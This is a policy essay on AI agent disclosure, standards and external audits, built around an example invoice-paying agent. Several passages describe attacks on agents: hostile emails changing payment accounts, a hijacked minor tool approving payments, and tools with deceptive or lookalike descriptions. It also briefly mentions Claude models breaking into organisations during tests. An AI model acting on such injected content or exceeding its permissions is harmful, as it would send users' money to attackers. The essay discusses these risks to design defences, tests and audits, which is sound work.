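A published principle can become evidence against the company that wrote it. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can take action against companies whose public statements mislead customers, and California can fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework. If the invoice agent's developer promises that the stop button always prevents further payments, and a payment goes out after a stop, the customer can cite that promise against the developer.

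This gives lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording, although the evidence that this reason influences agent developers is indirect. Charnock and colleagues recognise that admitting to limited human oversight could attract regulators' attention, and that summaries cannot fully remove the risk to a company's reputation.

Developers can reduce the legal risk of publishing by reporting results instead of making guarantees. The statement "In November, 3 of 200 payments still went out after a stop" remains true even if the same failure happens again in December. Staying silent is also legally risky, since a customer who loses money may ask why the developer never mentioned a failure it knew about.

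Documentation also takes staff time, and products change fast. Codex grew from about 621,000 lines of code to 1.12 million between April and July 2026. Barbaste and colleagues found that counts of tools and features went out of date within weeks, while descriptions of a scaffold's basic structure stayed accurate much longer. A developer could therefore describe the structure once and use software to generate the list of permissions for each release. Generating that list should become easier as developers move rules from prompts into configuration files, a trend Barbaste and colleagues also observed.

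Testing an agent costs more than documenting it. Charnock and colleagues note that demanding agent benchmarks require careful setup and a lot of computing power, although the leading companies already publish such scores when they release models. A small firm building an invoice agent can more plausibly say it can't afford this testing. Cost is a less convincing excuse for not answering questions about existing safeguards, yet few developers gave substantive comments even on the draft entries that Staufer and colleagues sent them.

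### The fear of speeding up AI

Some people withhold information because they believe AI is advancing too fast for society to prepare. In the post *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued against applying this concern to evaluations of agents. He wanted ARC Evals, the group that later became METR, to share more test tasks, results and descriptions of agents' strengths and weaknesses, even if these revealed small improvements in agent design.

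Part of the argument is that agents are a relatively safe route to powerful AI. An agent works through steps that people can read, and a good scaffold lets developers reach a given level of ability with a weaker model. Christiano also worried about an "overhang", in which companies spend billions on models and little on scaffolds, so that a small later investment in scaffolds could cause a sudden jump in ability. Earlier work on agents would use up some of the easy improvements and slow later progress.

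Christiano put rough numbers on this. If better agents speed up AI progress by one day now, perhaps half a day comes back later. A day of preparation may be worth twice as much later, when researchers can study dangerous systems directly and governments can see what they are responding to. The value returned is then

0.5 × 2 = 1,

which exactly offsets the day lost. Christiano considered anything from 0 to 0.9 days plausible for the time returned. With the same doubling, the net result ranges from a loss of one day to a gain of 0.8. The sign is uncertain, and Christiano advised against speeding up agents deliberately as a way to improve safety.

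The case for publishing evaluations depends more on what people learn from them. Developers who underestimate a system take too few precautions, and governments respond to capabilities they know about. Christiano thought outsiders would learn the most from publication, while the people pushing AI forward fastest already understood the models well. His "wild guess" in the post was that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities are 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from acceleration.

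Commenters mostly disputed the claim that agents are safe. One expected companies to train agents end to end on complicated tasks, which would make them harder to audit than systems built from readable steps. Christiano replied that breaking problems into such steps would keep adding to what models could do. Later evidence is mixed. Scaffolds still make a large difference on ARC-AGI-3, but mini-SWE-agent does well with hardly any scaffold, and a model's written reasoning can be misleading. The commenter who expected end-to-end training still thought that sharing information about capabilities was probably good overall, so the case for evaluations doesn't depend on agents being safe.

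Another commenter distinguished between testing a design that others will soon build anyway and building a better one that they would not have tried. This distinction can help developers decide what to publish. Fear of acceleration may justify withholding a new memory method that could make many agents more capable. It is a poor reason to hide a safeguard, such as the bank's refusal of payments above 2,000 euros, because publishing that rule makes no agent more capable. The overhang argument has also weakened since 2023, because companies now invest heavily in scaffolds.

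### Why sellers might disclose without being forced

Economic theory suggests that secrecy should be hard to maintain. In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that when disclosure is free and buyers can verify claims, sellers reveal the quality of their products because buyers treat silence as a bad sign.

In a hypothetical market, five firms sell invoice agents of quality 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If a firm discloses its quality, buyers pay it exactly what its agent is worth. Buyers know the five qualities but not which silent firm has which, so they pay each silent firm a price equal to the average quality of all the silent firms. They recalculate this average whenever a firm discloses.

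If all five firms stay silent, each receives 3, the average quality. The best firm can get 5 by disclosing, so it does. The average of the remaining four then falls to 2.5, so the firm of quality 4 discloses too. This continues until only the worst firm is silent, and buyers then know its quality.

Now suppose disclosure costs each firm 1.2.

| Firms still silent | Payment for staying silent | Best silent firm's payment if it discloses, after the cost | Its decision |
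|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.0 | 5 − 1.2 = 3.8 | Disclose |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 4 − 1.2 = 2.8 | Disclose |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2.0 | 3 − 1.2 = 1.8 | Stay silent |

Only the two best firms disclose. The firm of quality 3 stays silent even though its agent is better than buyers assume, because proving this would cost more than the firm would gain. If the cost fell to 0.6, this firm would disclose too, since it would keep 2.4 after the cost, more than the 2 it gets by staying silent. A cheaper way to document and test agents could lead more developers to disclose without a legal requirement.

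### Where the market for agents differs

Buyers can check some claims about agents more easily than others. With a test account, a buyer can confirm that a bank enforces a 2,000-euro limit on an agent's payments. It is much harder to check that an agent resists prompt injection, and a careless developer can claim this as easily as a careful one. If buyers distrust all such claims, the careful developer gains little from its better safeguards.

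The model also assumes that every firm knows its own quality. A developer that has never tested its stop button has nothing to reveal, so its silence doesn't prove that the button fails. Buyers also may not notice when a firm stays silent. If they always paid silent firms 3, regardless of which firms had already disclosed, the firms of quality 1 and 2 would have no reason to disclose, even if disclosure were free.

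Some of the harm from agents falls on people and organisations that did not buy them, such as the organisations that Claude models broke into during tests. Customers may pay more for an agent that protects their own money, but they have less reason to pay for one that protects strangers. Developers could therefore leave the risks to strangers undisclosed even if buyers are well informed.

In the AI Agent Index, a few developers disclose a lot and most disclose very little. This pattern resembles the version of the model that includes a cost of disclosure. It does not confirm the model, because the developers that disclose most are also among the largest, with more staff to write documents and more legal duties to publish them.

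### What developers gain by publishing

The most obvious reward for disclosure is trust. Charnock and colleagues argue that disclosure gives people a record to check a company's later claims against, and that companies may improve their practices to look better than their rivals. A firm choosing between two invoice agents has good reason to prefer the one whose payment limits it can test. It is unclear how much extra business this brings a developer.

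Procurement rules could make that preference a condition of purchase. In the example with a disclosure cost of 1.2, suppose a large customer refuses to buy from any silent firm, so that silent firms earn nothing. The firm of quality 2 now gains 0.8 by disclosing, and the firms above it gain more, so only the worst of the five stays silent. Business customers also need documentation to use the controls they pay for. For example, Codex lets a company's administrators set restrictions that individual users cannot override, but administrators who don't know about this feature can't use it.

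A developer that publishes early can also influence what others adopt. Eight of the eleven scaffolds that Barbaste and colleagues studied support the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in 2024 as a way to connect agents to tools. Anthropic gained an advantage when other developers adopted a format its own products already used. It may have published the protocol for that reason, but this is an inference.

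The same incentive may soon apply to safety. In August 2026 an NVIDIA-led alliance of more than 120 organisations proposed a confidential exchange for reports of AI security incidents and near-misses (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). Its backers want to focus on learning instead of blame, which could make companies less afraid to report failures. The exchange might also publish reusable tests and recommended configurations based on members' reports. The draft says no single company should control the findings, but companies that contribute will supply much of the evidence. Customers may later ask a developer that stays out to pass tests based on its rivals' agents.

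## Turning principles into standards

Customers can't easily compare two invoice agents if one developer reports how often its stop button fails and the other says only that it has one. A standard gives developers a common requirement to meet and common terms for reporting on it. Turning a principle into such a requirement takes several steps, and most of what governments and standards bodies had published on agents by December 2026 had gone through only some of them.

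### From a principle to a legal duty

Least privilege is the principle that an agent should have only the access its task requires. Two developers can agree on it and still build very different invoice-processing agents, because the principle doesn't define the task or the access it needs.

Guidance explains how to apply a principle. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and five other cyber security agencies advise developers to check an agent's permissions at every request, because a decision made at start-up may be out of date an hour later. In their fictional example, a purchasing agent has broad access to a company's financial systems, email and contracts. The company reviews this access only once, when it installs the agent. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted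 agent carried out every action. The invoice agent's developer could learn a lot from this example, but the agencies recommend practices without setting a pass mark.

A list of safeguards turns advice into items that a developer can tick off. *Cybersecurity Recommendations for Securing AI Agents* (2026), from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, offers controls and a checklist of secure defaults. A list for the invoice agent might require that the bank pay only listed suppliers, that the agent be unable to edit supplier records, and that a credential expire after ten minutes. But developers may tick the last item on different evidence, such as trying an expired credential at the bank or reading about expiry in a manual.

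A recognised body defines the terms in an agreed standard. SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls for US federal systems, already includes least privilege and applies it to users and to software acting on their behalf. For agents, a committee would still have to decide when a task ends. The invoice agent's task could end when the bank confirms the payment, when the clerk reads the report, or when the scaffold closes the run. If the clerk reads Friday's report on Monday, the second definition would let the agent use the bank account all weekend.

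A certifiable requirement adds a test, a pass condition and a record that somebody else can check. For the invoice agent, it might look like this:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Requirement | For each invoice, systems outside the model let the agent read only the invoice, the matching order and the supplier's record. They let it make one payment, to the account in that record and for no more than the amount on the order. This access ends when the bank confirms the payment, when somebody stops the run, or after ten minutes, whichever comes first. |
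| Test | The tester replaces the model with a script and processes 40 invoices with dummy money. For each invoice, the script tries to open a payroll file, open another supplier's record, edit a supplier record, pay an unlisted account, pay one euro too much, pay twice, widen its own access, and use the credential after the access ends. It makes each attempt once as the main agent and once as a sub-agent. It also makes the one permitted payment. |
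| Pass condition | All 640 forbidden attempts fail, and all 40 permitted payments go through. |
| Evidence to keep | The script, the permission settings, the scaffold's version number, the tester's name, the date, and the bank's and file server's own records of every attempt. The developer repeats the test after any change to the scaffold, tools or permissions. |

The test uses a script because a well-trained model might refuse to pay a stranger, and the tester would then not learn whether the bank would have refused too. The script also keeps the result valid when the developer changes the model. The test includes permitted payments because an agent with no connection to the bank would otherwise pass. A single successful breach fails the agent, since an attacker who finds a gap in ordinary software can usually use it again. The developer still needs separate tests of the model's judgment,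 for example on a false invoice that matches a real order.

When a requirement becomes a legal duty, its wording often stays the same but who has to meet it changes. US federal agencies must apply SP 800-53, but a private firm can ignore it unless a contract or regulator requires it. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that NIST's frameworks often influence procurement and what supervisors expect, though they are not binding regulations. A large customer could therefore make the test above a condition of purchase long before any legislature considered it.

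Guidance from a bank supervisor can come close to imposing a duty. The OCC (2026), the US agency that supervises national banks, wrote a framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of AI, including for payments. It suggests stricter controls where failure could have greater consequences, however simple the technology. A basic rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. The controls are illustrative, and most of the text says what a bank "could" or "may" do. If a bank offered the invoice agent to its customers, an examiner could question the bank about the agent's permitted actions, but the framework sets no fixed payment limit that the bank could break.

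Legislators can also create legal duties before the supporting standards are finished, as the European Union did with its AI Act. The Act left much of the technical detail to standards bodies, which were still working on it when some of the duties took effect.

### American work on agent standards

NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* set three aims in February 2026: industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. CSO Online (2026) called the initiative a "listening exercise", and ten months later that still fairly describes much of it. NIST has asked companies about agent security, invited them to listening sessions and sought comments on agents' identity. NIST's list of recent work by the centre that runs the initiative includes practices for handling incidents and several model evaluations,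 but no standard for building agents.

In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST asks how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions. According to ExecutiveGov, the project would exclude systems that consist only of a language model, so it is specifically about models with tools. NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* reports that the agency has published a summary of the comments, is still collecting more, and has yet to draft a project description.

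The access an agent needs is easier to determine in advance for some agents than for others. An invoice agent's needs follow from the purchase order, so software can work them out before the model reads anything. But a coding agent may discover halfway through a task that it needs a file nobody mentioned. A standard could require a new, logged permission for each unforeseen need, though a developer might satisfy this rule by granting every request automatically.

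NIST is also adapting SP 800-53 through "overlays", which select and adjust controls for a particular kind of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* plans one overlay for single agents and another for groups of agents. The most advanced document on the project's page is a January 2026 outline for predictive AI, such as systems that score loan applications. The single-agent overlay would probably be the most useful of NIST's projects for a developer, because it would start from controls that auditors already know how to check.

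Developers don't have to wait for it. NIST said in August that credentials limited to a narrow purpose and a particular recipient already exist, although the standards behind them will have to evolve for agents. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the same series of posts in October.

The centre in charge, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has changed its name to match the White House's new term for AI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, the centre, now called CAISSI, will help industry develop voluntary standards and represent American interests against foreign regulation that it considers burdensome. It cannot compel developers to adopt anything.

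### Work elsewhere

In May 2026, the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom and two American agencies, CISA and the NSA, published guidance that is much more detailed than anything NIST has issued on building agents. They want each agent to have its own cryptographic identity, and they want a registry of approved agents, with all others refused access. They also say that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. Several of these practices could become requirements with little rewriting. For instance, an auditor could test the registry by trying to connect an agent that isn't on it.

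The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) has released guidance on how a harness affects security, governance and operational risk. An earlier ASD update mainly concerned the use of harnesses in cyber defence.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026, four months before the international meeting that produced the ten principles. The framework advises organisations that deploy agents to limit the agents' tools and permissions in advance, make named people accountable, and test and monitor the whole system.

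In May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and other government bodies issued opinions on agents. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) count these opinions among the country's targeted AI rules. TC260, the committee responsible for China's national cyber security standards, published the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. The framework is guidance on AI in general, but TC260 also drafts national standards, some of which China makes mandatory.

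The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, has a recommendation, ITU-T F.748.46, that sets requirements and evaluation methods for agents built on large pre-trained models. In July 2026 the ITU launched a focus group on agents' identity and trustworthiness. Constantin (2026), in *UN’s digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy*, describes such a group as the agency's usual way of gathering experts before a formal standard exists. The ITU scheduled the group's first meeting for 30 November and 1 December, and its technical reports will not count as ITU recommendations.

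ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023 by the main international standards organisations, specifies how an organisation should manage AI, including its policies, risk assessments and reviews. An outside body can certify that an organisation meets the standard. The certificate covers the organisation's management system, so the auditor might confirm that the invoice agent's developer assesses the risk of wrong payments without testing whether the agent can be made to send one.

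The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that compiles widely used lists of software risks, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The list includes tool misuse and the abuse of identity and privilege. Developers can use it to decide what to defend against, but they need something else to show that their defences work. OWASP has since added a maturity framework that helps organisations judge whether their governance has kept up with their use of agents (Poireault, 2026, *OWASP Introduces Agentic AI Security Maturity Framework*).

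European harmonised standards would have the most legal weight. Two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing them for the AI Act and missed their original deadline of April 2025. Once the European Commission publishes a reference to such a standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the corresponding duties. The standards mainly concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The Act requires these systems to keep logs and to let a person interrupt them. Paying suppliers' invoices is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so these duties probably would not apply to the invoice agent.

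| Document or project | Does it bind anyone? | Does it cover the scaffold? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative | No | Yes, especially identity, permissions and protocols |
| NIST's control overlays | The underlying controls bind federal agencies | Planned for single agents and groups of agents |
| Six agencies' joint guidance | No | Yes, including tools, memory, permissions and logs |
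| ASD's harness guidance | No | Yes, the scaffold is its subject |
| Singapore's agentic framework | No | Yes |
| TC260's governance framework | No | Only as part of AI in general |
| ITU-T F.748.46 | Only where a country makes it compulsory | Yes, as part of the agent |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Only through a contract or law | Indirectly, through the organisation's procedures |
| OWASP's Top 10 for agents | No | Yes, as a list of risks |
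| EU harmonised standards | Voluntary, with a legal benefit for those who comply | Yes, if the agent counts as high-risk |

None of the documents specific to agents sets a binding requirement like the one for the invoice agent. Qiao and colleagues found a similar gap at the national level. They assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026, and fewer than 30% (at most seven countries) had relatively stable arrangements for mitigating risks, constraining permissions and controlling deployment. Most of the 24 were better prepared institutionally than in technical evaluation or compliance checking.

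### What interoperability protocols leave open

The technical standards that developers have adopted fastest have a different purpose, which is to let agents and tools from different companies work together. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) defines how a scaffold finds and calls the tools a server offers. A bank could offer a tool named "pay", with fields for an account, an amount and a reference, and any scaffold that supports MCP could use it without custom code. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, does something similar for agents with different owners. The printing company's agent could publish what it can do and how to contact it. The invoice agent could then ask it about a bill and track the request's progress.

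Both protocols can deliver a correctly formatted request to pay a thief. The format specifies where the account number goes but not whether the number belongs to a listed supplier, whether the clerk must approve the payment, or how much the agent may spend in a day. MCP lets providers label a tool as read-only or as able to destroy data, but the label is only a hint, and a dishonest provider can describe a payment tool as harmless.

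The six cyber security agencies warn that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, and that attackers may publish tools under names similar to those of legitimate ones. They recommend writing descriptions in a consistent format, without persuasive language. A protocol could enforce a format, but a person or another program would still have to check that the tool matched its description.

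The largest gap is in delegated authority. South (2025) argues in *The new frontier of authorization, authentication, and security* that protocols such as MCP show the need for clearer practice on proving who an agent is and what it may do, and treats delegation as an open question for researchers and companies. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for online identity, told NIST that existing identity systems can't reliably give people and agents the expected level of fine-grained control over access. Until those systems improve, a valid login at the bank won't prove that the clerk wanted a payment.

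In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar calls for open standards for cryptographic proof that a person authorised a transaction, and within what limits. Shikiar heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards. For the printing company's bill, the clerk's device could sign a statement that permits one payment of up to 1,840 euros to the supplier's listed account. The bank would check the signature and the limits, whatever protocol delivered the request. If a hostile email changed the account number, the payment would no longer match the signed statement. Such a safety standard would work alongside MCP and A2A, but it would not help if the clerk signed the statement without reading it.

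Companies are also trying to make safeguards from different vendors work together. 林 (2026), in *AI Agent 安全新標準 跨產業聯盟力推企業通用模型*, reports that twelve vendors formed the Blueprint Alliance in September to develop a shared security model for agents, covering agent frameworks, MCP servers, identity and monitoring. The alliance plans to test whether one company's product can detect a risk and alert another company's product, which then acts on it. For example, a monitor that detected the invoice agent opening payroll files could alert the system that issues the agent's bank credentials.

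### Fast change and requirements on outcomes

Developers write broad principles because the technology changes quickly, and that is also an argument against early standards. Requiring every agent to use the dual LLM pattern, for example, might rule out a better design next year. The six agencies refer to "the immaturity of relevant standards" and warn that existing evaluations can give different results after small changes in wording. A certificate based on such an evaluation might be weak evidence that an agent is safe.

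A standard can last if it specifies little about how a particular AI system should work. Organisations can still use ISO/IEC 42001, which appeared in the same month as OpenAI's white paper on agents, for this reason. But because it specifies so little, they can't use it to establish whether an agent's payment limit works.

Requirements on outcomes offer a better compromise. Compare two possible rules for the invoice agent:

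- **Design:** The agent uses a separate model, without tools, to read incoming email.
- **Outcome:** No text in an incoming email can cause a payment to an account outside the supplier list.

A developer could meet the outcome rule with two models, with a program that ignores account numbers in emails, or with a bank that refuses unlisted accounts. If someone invents a better method, the committee doesn't have to amend the rule. The OCC takes a related approach, ranking AI uses by the consequences of failure instead of technical sophistication.

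But outcome rules depend on testing, and rare failures are hard to test for. In Anthropic's cyber security exercises, about one run in 23,500 failed. To rule out a failure rate that high with 95% confidence, a tester would need roughly 70,500 clean runs. Anyone with access to the settings, however, could check in minutes whether the sandbox had an open internet connection. For rare and serious failures, a standard should therefore also contain some design requirements, such as blocking outgoing traffic by default and keeping logs where the agent cannot edit them. These requirements are broad enough that they would still apply after most changes of model or scaffold.

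### Whose standard it becomes

Large companies have the staff to attend meetings and write long submissions, so they may shape a standard around what they already sell. Pillsbury encourages its clients to take part early because they may be able to shape standards before these affect procurement and supervision. ASD thanked Anthropic, Cisco, Microsoft, OpenAI and an Australian bank for their advice on its harness update. The four leaders of the ITU's focus group work for Thales, Cognizant, Huawei and the security company Knostic. The Blueprint Alliance is building on a framework that Okta, one of the vendors, had already developed.

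None of this proves that companies have captured a standard. Companies run the systems and know how those systems fail, and a committee without them might write requirements that nobody can meet. The text of a standard would be better evidence of capture. It would be suspicious if a standard required a particular vendor's identity service, or if every large developer already met it while smaller ones failed for reasons unrelated to safety.

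The cost of meeting a standard can favour large companies even if its wording is fair. Suppose a certificate costs 30,000 euros. A developer with 10,000 customers pays 3 euros per customer, while one with 100 customers pays 300. Free test scripts and dummy bank accounts would reduce this difference. But without a standard, small developers may have to answer a separate security questionnaire and run separate tests for each large customer.

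Governments also have a stake in which standards are adopted. CAISSI's mandate includes ensuring "U.S. dominance of international SI standards", and Chinese companies and agencies are active in the same international standards bodies. If rival countries adopt incompatible requirements, a developer may have to build the same safeguard twice. Requirements that specify outcomes would help as well, since two countries can accept the same test result without agreeing on whose technology should produce it.

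### Compliance on paper

A developer can satisfy a poorly written standard with documents alone. It might have a policy on least privilege, a completed risk assessment and a signed checklist, while the invoice agent can still pay any account. An organisation may take more risks once it is certified, for example by connecting the agent to its main bank account. A certificate from an immature standard would be a weak reason to disregard the six agencies' advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks.

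The requirement for the invoice agent reduces this problem because the evidence, such as a refused payment, comes from the bank and the file server rather than from a policy document. The developer must also repeat the test when permissions change. Otherwise the firm could pass with a supplier list of ten accounts and remove the list the next day. An auditor still has to verify that the tester used the same settings as customers do.

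The objections are weakest for access limits, agent identity and logging, which are among the most mature principles. Standards bodies could write requirements for these now and commit to revising or withdrawing each one by a set date, perhaps two years ahead. Requirements would be premature for failures that spread between agents and for the truthfulness of an agent's explanations, where guidance is more suitable until researchers develop dependable tests. If standards bodies waited for every principle to mature, customers would have to negotiate even the simplest safeguards contract by contract while protocols such as MCP connect their agents to more tools.

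## External audits and who answers for an agent

Customers usually learn of the evidence for a safeguard from the developer, even when that evidence comes from a bank's records. They have to trust that the developer ran the test honestly and on the same product it sells. An external audit should reduce the need for that trust, but how far it does depends on what the auditor examines. People use the word "audit" for three quite different jobs.

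### Three jobs called an audit

Auditors' most familiar job is checking procedures. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a service company's controls for areas such as security and confidentiality. A Type 1 report judges whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, the accountants also sample several months of records to see whether the controls worked. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 involves a similar check of how a company manages AI. These auditors could establish that the invoice agent's developer reviews every change to the scaffold and promptly cancels former employees' access. But they could also pass the company without testing how the agent handles a forged invoice.

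Behavioural testers do send the forged invoice. They could show that the bank refused every forbidden payment they tried and that a hostile email fooled the model in, say, 4 of 500 attempts, but not what the agent does in situations they left out or whether customers use the settings they tested.

An auditor can also judge whether the evidence supports a developer's safety claim. Suppose the developer claims that no email can make the agent pay an account outside the supplier list, because the bank refuses unlisted accounts, only the firm's staff can edit the list, and the agent has no other way to pay. The auditor might confirm the first two reasons and then find that the agent's file search can open a folder containing the firm's credit card details. The agent could still have passed every behavioural test if the testers tried only the payment tool.

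In May 2026, METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report on AI that automates research and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion (METR, 2026). One reason was that a survey cited in the report had too few respondents and questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk. An auditor can reject the argument for a claim without showing that the claim is false.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to use confidential information to verify the leading AI companies' safety claims and to evaluate the companies' systems and practices against standards. They wrote that auditing in this full sense did not yet exist.

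### What the auditor gets to see

| Access | What it adds for the invoice agent | What could still mislead the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Whether a test payment goes through | A test account with stricter settings than customers have |
| Internal records | Failures that customers reported and tests the developer never published | Missing or selected records |
| Staff | Why engineers released a version that could pay twice | Employees who are afraid to criticise their employer |
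| Code and model | Whether any path to the payment tool avoids the approval gate | Code that differs from what customers run |

As of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user, according to Brundage and colleagues. An agent developer can let an auditor examine its scaffold, but if it rents the model from another company, only that company can give the auditor access to the model's internals.

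An auditor with access to a company's staff may still face limits on publishing what staff say. Apollo Research has agreed to put a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. Under terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

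Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which rank audits by how much confidence they justify. At level 1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At level 2, they see more confidential information, depend less on the company's statements and consider risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Auditors would take less for granted at each, and at level 4 they could rule out significant deception by the company.

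A similar scale would suit the invoice agent. An auditor seeking basic assurance could read the developer's log of 3,000 test payments. A more sceptical auditor would get the bank's record of the same payments. An auditor who suspected the developer of deception could buy the agent through an ordinary customer, in case it had prepared a safer version for the audit.

But the proposal would probably not cover the invoice agent's developer, because Brundage and colleagues leave out companies that only deploy or integrate other companies' systems. They include companies that significantly extend a frontier model's abilities, for example by adding tool use, so the proposal might cover the maker of a powerful general agent.

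They also argue that an audit of a company further down the supply chain is fully credible only if somebody has audited the underlying model. This seems right for the invoice agent's judgment, such as whether it notices a suspicious request, but it is too strong for limits enforced outside the model, which an auditor can test without knowing anything about it.

### Who pays the auditor

A company that pays its auditor can also replace it. Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors that earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. They also cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters, in which the manufacturer had certified too much of its own work.

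Their remedies include disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. They also want a body that can discipline auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies, and urgent research into other ways to pay for audits. Customers could pay instead, through a fund that chose the auditor, but those who contributed nothing could still read the result.

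An evaluator that charges no fee can still depend on AI companies in other ways. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to be independent, with no equity in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it. METR took no payment for its assessment of Anthropic, and METR's *Updates* records about $71 million in funding commitments raised over six months. But METR acknowledges that AI companies have given it access and free tokens, the units in which they sell use of their models.

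Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic socially, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has there. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

Auditors' lack of authority is the most serious problem, because neither a different payer nor stricter rules on friendships would address it. An auditor that works by invitation has a reason to avoid offending whoever invited it. A legal right of access would help more, but no auditor of an ordinary agent has one.

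### When the scaffold changes the next week

An auditor might approve the invoice agent on Friday, only for the developer to replace the model on Wednesday. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when one of them changes. For the invoice agent, this might work as follows:

| Change | Findings that lapse | Findings that still hold |
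|---|---|---|
| New model | How often hostile emails fool the agent and when it consults the clerk | The bank's refusal of unlisted accounts |
| New tool for sending mail | What a hijacked agent could reveal to outsiders | The bank's payment limits |
| New way of summarising memory | Whether the agent retains an instruction to hold a payment | The cancellation of its credentials after a stop |
| New version of the bank's interface | Payment limits and the refusal of unlisted accounts | How often hostile emails fool the model |

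Repeating the whole audit for every release would be too expensive. If each audit cost 30,000 euros, auditing weekly releases would cost 1.56 million euros a year. Brundage and colleagues suggest periodic deep reviews of things that change slowly (such as governance), extra reviews after major releases or incidents, and automated monitoring of the rest. The invoice agent's auditor could visit once a year and supply a test script that runs on every release. The bank should send the results straight to the auditor, because a developer that collected them could leave out a week of bad results.

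The developer should also show each customer which version the auditor examined. A scaffold can compare its own version, model and permissions with those in the audit report and display a notice when they differ. This would catch changes made by the deployer, such as a higher payment limit, that the developer might not know about.

### What METR could conclude about Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a detailed example of what outsiders can learn from confidential evidence. It covers the pace of AI research at Anthropic, not agent design, so it provides no evidence on whether Claude Code's permissions or stop controls work.

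According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on its assessment of Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and use of AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

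METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain and would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was just below a twofold speedup, and that the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public statement was defensible, but a reader could easily have imagined a much lower number.

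METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny reports that, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety.

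Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on the central estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report. METR's disclosures at least let readers see where they have to rely on trust instead of evidence. METR also disclosed a possible conflict of interest. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

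An audit of the invoice agent would need much less secrecy, because its test results would give rivals little to copy. Apollo's terms with OpenAI set a useful limit on redactions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

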